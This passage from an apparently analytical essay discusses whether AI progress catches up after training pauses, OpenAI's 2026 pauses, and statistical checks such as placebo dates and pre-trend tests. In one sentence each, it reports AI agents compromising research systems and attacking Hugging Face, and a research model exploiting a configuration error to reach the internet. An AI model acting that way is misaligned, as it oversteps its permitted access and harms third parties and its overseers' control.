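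AI Impacts' essay gives several reasons to expect less catch-up. Companies learn from each training run how to carry out the next, larger one, so a company that skips a run has the chips for the following one but less of the experience. New models bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and can speed up research directly, so a pause delays all of these benefits. Catch-up also requires the restriction to end suddenly. If a government raises a limit on training a little each year, companies may never have a large store of unused computing power to exploit.

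### What happened to other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched history for technologies that had stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and had then caught up because something they depended on had kept improving. The review covered several hundred graphs across a database of 135 entries, most of them on costs and production, and 21 case studies of technological progress.

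It found one case in which faster growth followed a pause with an outside cause. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and the record then rose little until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely quickly for two years. The record did not quite return to its earlier trend, though, before another pause followed.

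The other cases in the review fit the idea less well:

| Technology | What happened | Why it is weak evidence for catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cables | Progress paused, then returned to the old trend | The pause came from a technical problem that needed three advances at once |
| Particle accelerators | Slow and fast periods alternated | Old designs reached their limits before new ones replaced them |
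| Alcohol in the United States | The government lifted Prohibition in 1933 after 13 years | Cost data are missing, and people drank less afterwards than before the ban |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists halted experiments in 1974 | Strict guidelines replaced the ban, so research did not resume freely |

Nuclear power illustrates how much full catch-up would require. In the United States, building costs fell in the 1960s, then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would make plants about ten times cheaper, returning costs to their 1960s level. If the old trend had continued unseen, removing the rules would make plants about a million times cheaper. Nobody expects that, though AI Impacts grants that the trend would probably have ended long ago.

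The review concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. It suggests three reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with lasting rules. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields. AI companies are also among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a long pause would leave less money for improving them. Racing cars had no such influence on jet engines, which aircraft makers would have improved anyway.

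One partial recovery in several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those technologies never had an outside pause to recover from. The review does not give the number that did. If only five did, the rate would be one in five. The review gives good reason not to assume full catch-up, but it cannot provide a probability.

Warships may be another example. The major naval powers agreed to limit their fleets in 1922, and the United States built an enormous navy after the limits ended in the late 1930s. But it was preparing for a world war and then fighting one, and would have built many ships even without the treaty, so the growth alone does not show how much was catch-up.

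Both sides of this debate mostly have pauses of several years in mind. A company that stops some of its training for two weeks is very unlikely to lose its investors, staff or chip suppliers, and it has little time to accumulate new chips. Catch-up after such a short pause would most plausibly come from researchers using the time to prepare experiments, fix software and analyse earlier results, then running the delayed work when training resumes.

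### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, which might seem to offer a test. The first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents compromised its research systems and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

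If all progress had stopped for those two weeks and OpenAI had recovered none of it, the cost at 15 points a year would be:

15 × 14 ÷ 365 = 0.6 ECI points

The index cannot show a change this small. Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, which is almost five times as wide as the likely effect of the pause. The revision of GPT-4's score described earlier was more than six times as large as that effect.

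Releases are also so irregular that a 14-day delay would be hard to notice, even if every score were exact. In Epoch AI's table, the three records after OpenAI's o1-mini followed gaps of 96, 104 and 16 days, with gains of 6.0, 2.0 and 2.4 points.

The pause was also only partial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, when OpenAI shut down a service used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted Astra, its most advanced model, because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for models in Astra's class fell by another 59.2% over the following week.

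Researchers moved much of that capacity to other work. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that models in Astra's class had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2% that week. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown, so we can't conclude from these figures that the restrictions were harmless.

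Work on other models may still help OpenAI catch up, since a training method tested on a smaller model can later improve a larger one. But it may also be a poor substitute for the interrupted work. The data measure where OpenAI used its chips, not how much it learned from using them. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

New monitoring may also slow research after the pause ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, this would reduce that activity by about 17%, since 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83. If research slowed as a result, the index's slope would change around the time of the pause. An analyst might then mistake the lasting effect of monitoring for a failure to catch up.

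OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, weeks after the pause. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said it had built Astra on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 specialised chips. OpenAI had probably done most of this training before the pause, because Astra was already advanced enough in early August to raise concerns about its hacking abilities. The release therefore probably doesn't show rapid catch-up, and any delay may affect later models instead.

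The second pause was shorter but covered more. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days and also affected internal use of frontier models, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days of progress amount to about 0.45 points. Even if OpenAI made up none of the time, the two pauses together would reduce progress by only about one point.

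### Rivals can hide the effect

A frontier index shows even less of the effect, because rivals can keep raising it. Suppose the leading company has a score of 170, its closest rival has 168, and both normally gain 15 points a year. If the leader halts for three months, the rival passes it after about seven weeks and reaches 171.75 by the end of the halt. The frontier is then 2 points below its old trend, while the leader is 3.75 points below its own.

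The lead can change quickly. In Epoch AI's table, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed OpenAI's o1 for the highest score on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 days later. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, so a delay at OpenAI would not necessarily have lowered the frontier.

Rivals further behind need more time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. These figures also come from an illustrative scenario, but they show how a leader's pause can slow its rivals by giving them less to copy.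 The rivals' progress is therefore not a clean estimate of what would have happened without the pause.

An analyst can avoid part of this problem by following only the best model from the company that paused. That leaves fewer observations, and each one still depends on when the company chooses to release a model.

There is still little outside research on the 2026 pauses. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) reported on 1 September not having seen great analysis of how much capability or economic benefit the world loses for each unit of time that companies stop or slow frontier training. OpenAI's figures on computing power are more informative than a public index because they show a response within days. The company could also test saved versions of its models on a fixed set of tasks throughout training, including before and after each pause. That would provide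 a regular series of measurements instead of a few irregular releases, and it could show whether the models improved faster after the restart and for how long.

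## Testing a baseline before relying on it

Most tests of a baseline use the months before the event. If a baseline predicts those months badly, or shows an effect on a date when nothing happened, there is little reason to trust it after the event.

### Forecasting years that have already happened

The simplest test is to hide the last part of the pre-event window, fit the baseline to the rest, and compare its forecast with the hidden values. Because those values predate the event, a large forecast error must come from the baseline or from some other change in the series.

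The yearly OECD counts that Raghupathi and colleagues published are inconsistent with their own totals, but they can still illustrate the method. Each forecast below uses only the counts from 2014 to the year before:

| Year | Average | Straight line | Constant percentage growth | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 139 | 379 | 884 | 423 |
| 2021 | 180 | 473 | 1,153 | 512 |
| 2022 | 221 | 566 | 1,412 | 634 |
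| 2023, after ChatGPT | 267 | 673 | 1,698 | 892 |

With the average as the baseline, incidents in 2023 were 3.3 times the expected number. The same method gives 2.8 to 3.0 times the expected number in each of the three previous years, so it would show a large effect even in a year without an event. A constant-growth baseline errs in the other direction, forecasting more than twice the recorded count in all three test years.

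The straight line did much better. The recorded counts were 8% to 12% above its forecasts for 2020 to 2022, then 33% above its forecast for 2023. So the 2023 count seems unusually high, even allowing for the fact that the line's earlier forecasts were also too low. But three test years are very few, and the last of them, 2022, includes ChatGPT's first month.

The held-out period should be as long as the period the analyst later wants to forecast, because a trend line that is accurate one year ahead may be far off after three. An analyst who tries many baselines and keeps the one with the smallest error should expect larger errors in later forecasts, because its small error was partly luck. No test on earlier data can reveal a second change that coincides with the event, such as a new rule for what a database accepts.

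### Giving the event a false date

The analyst can also rerun the whole analysis as if the event had happened on a placebo date, when nothing relevant happened. A good method should find no effect there, except occasionally by chance.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, tried this on the language of 638,937 abstracts from preprints in AI, quantitative biology, statistics and medicine, posted between January 2015 and April 2026. For each feature, such as how often a word appears, they fitted a segmented regression with a break at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To make features comparable, they divided the change in yearly slope by the standard deviation of the feature's monthly values before the release.

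They then refitted the models with false events in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The medical series starts in 2019, so it allowed only the last of these dates. The table gives some of the results:

| Field and feature | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Real date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, "across" | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.19 | 4.80 | 6.10 |
| AI, em-dash | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 2.35 |
| AI, depth of sentence structure | −0.51 | −0.58 | −0.80 | −1.20 | −2.13 |
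| Statistics, syllables per word | 2.23 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 3.20 | 2.75 |
| Medicine, "moreover" | | | | 0.38 | −0.59 |

Hubarava and Ineichen compared estimated effects at ChatGPT's real release date and at false dates, for five language features in each of four fields. The real date gave the largest effect in 19 of the 20 comparisons, all except syllables per word in statistics. But 64 of the 65 estimates at false dates were in the same direction as the estimate at the real date. Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that the language was already drifting before ChatGPT and that the changes were generally larger around its release.

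The real date came first in 19 of the 20 comparisons, far more than the about 5 or 6 expected if it were no different from the false dates. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same features tended to change in all four fields, so the comparisons partly repeat one another. Hubarava and Ineichen also picked the five features for their large effects at the real date, which gave that date an advantage.

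### One break or steady acceleration?

Even with better-chosen features, the pattern would fit two very different histories. In one, the series is straight until November 2022 and then becomes steeper. A model with a false break in January 2021 still has to fit the steeper stretch, so it picks up part of the real effect. If p is the share of months after the false date that also come after the real one, then:

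effect at false date = effect at real date × (3p² − 2p³)

Of the 64 months from January 2021 to April 2026, 42 come after the release. The share of months after the release, p, is therefore about 0.66, and the effect measured at the false date is 73% of the real effect.

In the other history, nothing special happens in 2022. The word becomes more common by a constant percentage each month, so its slope keeps rising. A break placed later in such a series gives a larger slope change, and the real date wins simply because it is the latest. The table compares both histories with the results for "across", as a share of the effect at the real date:

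| False date | Observed for "across" | One break in November 2022 | Doubling every two years, no break |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 49% | 38% | 54% |
| January 2019 | 60% | 47% | 61% |
| January 2020 | 69% | 58% | 69% |
| January 2021 | 79% | 73% | 78% |

The unbroken series fits slightly better, but only because its two-year doubling time was chosen to match. If the slope rises by a fixed amount each month instead of a fixed percentage, every date gives the same effect, so not every accelerating series gives this pattern. The calculations weight every month equally and assume that the refitted models kept the data from after November 2022. Hubarava and Ineichen do not say whether they kept those data. If they dropped them, the effects at false dates must come from earlier drift.

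The em-dash results suggest a third history, in which usage changed well after the release date. In AI abstracts, the effects at the false dates were 20%, 34%, 41% and 50% of the effect at the real date, lower than a break in November 2022 would produce. A single break in January 2024 would give 26%, 32%, 41% and 55%, which is much closer and agrees with the late rise of em-dashes in medical papers. If so, the release date is also a false date, though closer to the change than the others.

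Testing placebo dates after the release would help to tell these histories apart. As the assumed date moves later, the effect should shrink if there was a single break in November 2022, but keep growing if there was steady acceleration. Gradual adoption of chatbots could also make it grow, so this test might not settle the cause. Hubarava and Ineichen do not claim that chatbots caused the changes.

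### When the false dates find too much

Brogly and McElroy tested their 175 features of news headlines at the releases of both ChatGPT and Copilot, which took 350 regressions. If nothing had changed and the tests worked properly, about 5% would pass the usual threshold by chance:

350 × 0.05 = 17.5

After at least one of the two releases, 104 of the 175 features changed, far more than would be expected by chance. But 91 of these had also changed after GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 or Gopher. Too few people used those models for them to have altered the world's headlines, so the tests were detecting something other than the releases' effects.

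Brogly and McElroy kept only the other 13 features, using GPT-3 and Gopher as controls. Yet in their results, seven of the 13 changed after one of these controls. Only six features changed after ChatGPT or Copilot but not after either control.

Luck could easily produce six. Suppose that no model had any effect, but that a faulty test finds a change in 59% of features at any date, the same share as 104 out of 175. If the results at different dates are independent, the chance that a feature changes at the real date but at neither control date is:

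0.59 × 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.10

That is about 17 features out of 175. Results at different dates are probably not independent, so the number is only a rough guide, but it shows why removing the features that failed is a poor remedy. A method that finds effects at many false dates needs a better baseline. The headlines also end in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, so the study could have missed a later effect.

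### Outcomes the event should not affect

A placebo outcome is a series that the event should not affect but the suspected error would. For Tesla's Autosteer, it could be the rate, per mile driven, at which other vehicles hit parked Teslas, since steering software cannot prevent those collisions. If that rate also seemed to fall by 40% after installation, the missing miles would be the likely cause.

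For a chatbot release, the self-driving incidents suggested earlier as a comparison series could also serve as a placebo outcome. A jump in both series would suggest that reporting had changed.

Passing a placebo test provides little reassurance when the placebo outcome has few incidents. Suppose a database normally gains four self-driving incidents in six months, and the analyst treats nine or more as a sign that reporting has changed. With no change, that would happen about 2% of the time. If reporting doubled, the expected number would rise to eight, but the count would reach nine or more only 41% of the time, so the analyst would usually miss the change.

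### Were the two groups already drifting apart?

Because difference-in-differences requires parallel trends, analysts usually check whether the affected group and the comparison group moved in parallel before the event. They compare the gap between the groups in each earlier period with the gap in the last period before the event. If none of the differences is statistically significant, the study passes the check.

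Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, showed that this test often misses trends large enough to seriously bias a result. Roth searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with a plot of this kind, 12 of which had the data and other details needed for the analysis. None of the 12 discussed how large a trend its data could rule out.

For each paper, Roth calculated how steep a straight-line divergence would have to be for the test to detect it half the time, and how that divergence would affect the results. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true average effect 5% of the time. With this divergence, the intervals missed it 9% to 76% of the time, depending on the paper, with a median of 45%. In the paper with the 76% miss rate, the bias was larger than the reported effect. With a divergence that the test would detect 80% of the time, the intervals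 missed the true effect 14% to 98% of the time.

The test is so weak because a divergence that is hard to detect in noisy data before the event can still distort the estimate afterwards. With one period before the reference and one after it, a steady divergence is equally large on both sides. If the test detects it half the time, the estimate will therefore show a statistically significant false effect half the time. Adding periods before the event helps, but adding periods after it increases the distortion because the divergence keeps growing.

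Roth's main figures are for gaps that grow linearly. A gap that grows by a fixed percentage each period would be harder to detect, since it is small before the event and large afterwards. Series of AI incidents may well diverge this way.

### Why passing can make things worse

Studies that pass a test of their baseline are not a random selection. Suppose the true gap between two regions is 0, 5 and 10 incidents in three successive quarters, and an event at the start of the third has no effect. Without noise, an analyst who uses the second quarter as the baseline would see the gap rise by 5 before the event and by 5 after it, and would mistake the second rise for an effect.

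Suppose chance lowers the measured gap in the second quarter to 1. The earlier rise is only 1, so the study passes, but the later rise is 9. If chance instead raises the gap to 9, the earlier rise is 9 and the study probably fails, although the later rise is only 1. Studies that pass therefore tend to be those in which noise in the reference quarter hides the earlier trend and exaggerates the effect.

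Roth calculated how passing the test changes the bias when there is a divergence that the test detects half the time. Passing increased the bias in the average effect for 10 of the 12 papers, by up to 48%, and the bias in the first-period effect for nine papers, by up to 103%. For the others, it reduced the bias by up to 29%.

Journals still have reason to use the test, because it also removes some bad studies. Suppose half of all studies have a biased comparison group. The test passes half of these and 95% of the sound ones, and the biased studies that pass have a bias 20% larger than the average biased study. If journals publish only studies that pass, 34% of published studies are biased instead of 50%, and the average bias falls by 17%. But if 90% of all studies have a biased comparison group, the same rule raises the average bias by 10%. The test does the most harm where good comparison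 groups are rare, as they are after a worldwide AI release.

A baseline test can miss a divergence even in a large sample. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports simulations with a sample of 1,000 in which the test detected a divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time. Comparisons of AI incidents usually involve only a handful of countries or companies.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proposes a version of the test that uses only observations from before the event or from groups it never reached. This avoids the selection problem only if the random errors have the same variance and are uncorrelated, conditions that monthly incident counts rarely meet.

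*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) reverses the burden of proof by requiring the analyst to show that any earlier divergence was negligible. Suppose the gap grew by an estimated 1 incident a quarter, with a standard error of 2, and the analyst considers anything up to 3 harmless. The usual test finds no significant divergence, because the estimate is only half a standard error from zero. An equivalence test at the 5% level fails, because the 90% interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3 and so includes values above 3. In the paper, equivalence tests on data from a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky cast doubt on effects that the usual tests had not called into question.

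Both kinds of test use only pre-event data. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that even exactly parallel trends before an event do not guarantee parallel trends after it.

### Putting bounds on the error

Instead of asking whether a comparison group passes, an analyst can ask how wrong it would have to be to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, assume that the gap between the groups, leaving out any effect of the event, changes by no more than a chosen multiple M of its largest earlier change:

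change per period after the event ≤ M × largest change per period before it

Suppose a safeguard seems to have reduced incidents by 12 a quarter, and the largest earlier change in the gap between two quarters was 5. With M = 1, the gap could have moved by up to 5 in each later quarter without the safeguard, in either direction. These movements can add up. Leaving sampling error aside, an estimated fall of 12 then has the following bounds:

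| Quarters after the event | Possible error | True effect | M at which the sign is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Fall of 7 to 17 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 10 | Fall of 2 to 22 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 15 | Between a rise of 3 and a fall of 27 | 0.8 |

After one quarter, the safeguard clearly reduced incidents unless the gap moved by more than 2.4 times its largest earlier movement. After three quarters, the same estimate is no longer enough to tell whether incidents fell or rose. The real intervals would be wider because Rambachan and Roth's method also allows for sampling error in both the effect and the earlier changes.

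If the gap was already changing steadily, it makes more sense to extend the earlier trend and limit how much its slope may change from one period to the next. Suppose the gap had been falling by 3 a quarter before the safeguard, and its slope can change by at most 1 each quarter. After one quarter, the gap would have fallen by 2 to 4 without the safeguard, which leaves 8 to 10 of the estimated fall of 12 as the effect. After three quarters, it would have fallen by 3 to 15 anyway, so the sign of the effect is again uncertain.

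The data cannot determine M. Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the event as after it and the disturbances are likely to be similar in size. A famous AI release may disturb reporting more than anything in the previous few years, which would justify a larger value. If a study reports the smallest M at which the sign of the effect becomes uncertain, readers can judge for themselves whether M could be that large.

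### Trying every reasonable window and shape

A single-series baseline has no comparison group, but the analyst can still vary the choices behind it. The following results show how far the OECD count for 2023 was above or below the baseline for three windows and three shapes:

| Pre-event window | Average | Straight line | Constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | +234% | +33% | −47% |
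| 2018–2022 | +106% | +25% | +9% |
| 2020–2022 | +71% | +22% | +15% |

The baselines are not equally credible, although together their results could support almost any conclusion. The forecasts of earlier years already count against the average and against constant growth since 2014. For the window starting in 2018, the line and constant growth both pass a similar test. Fitted only to 2018–2021, they forecast 601 and 673 incidents for 2022, and the recorded count of 634 was within 6% of each.

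Measured against the baselines that pass, 2023 is between 9% and 33% above expectation. The shortest window has too few points to test, but its two trend estimates fall in the same range. This range is much narrower than the full table's, and every value in it is a rise. It still doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the rise, or whether the rise was in harm or in press coverage.

Because the baseline options all use the same few counts, the number that agree does not measure the strength of the evidence. An analyst could add ten slightly different windows and get ten more rises. The analyst also needs to justify which options are reasonable without relying on the result, which may be hard after seeing it.

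### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration deals with this problem by fixing the choices in advance. The analyst deposits a dated plan in a public registry before seeing the outcome. For the effect of a release on incidents, the plan should specify at least four things:

- The date of the event, such as the day anyone could first use the model, and whether an earlier announcement counts.
- The pre-event window, including what to do if the database changed its rules during it.
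- The shape of the baseline and the method of calculating standard errors.
- The lag, meaning which months after the event should show the effect and which to leave out.

A preregistered plan prevents an analyst from trying nine baselines and reporting the most striking result. It also lets readers see which results were predicted and which were found by searching. The plan is most convincing when it is registered before the data exist. Hubarava and Ineichen describe November 2022 as prespecified, and it is an obvious choice, but by 2026 many researchers had already seen how scientific writing changed after that date. An analyst could avoid this problem by registering a single plan now that covers every major release in the next two years.

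The main objection to registering a baseline in advance is that nobody may know the right shape yet, so the plan can commit an analyst to a bad baseline. Czuma's registered date for the em-dash studies turned out to be well before most of the rise, and a straight line from that date produced a drop that never happened.

One option is to register a rule for choosing the shape of the trend. The analyst could list three shapes in the plan, hold out the last year before the event, and use whichever shape forecasts that year best. The choice then depends on the data but not on the effect. This works for the trend before the event but not for the shape of the effect itself, such as how quickly people adopt a new model, because data from before the release can't show that. The analyst can instead register several lags and report the results for all of them. If the data then suggest an unlisted shape,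 the analyst can report that too, labelled as a finding to test on the next release.
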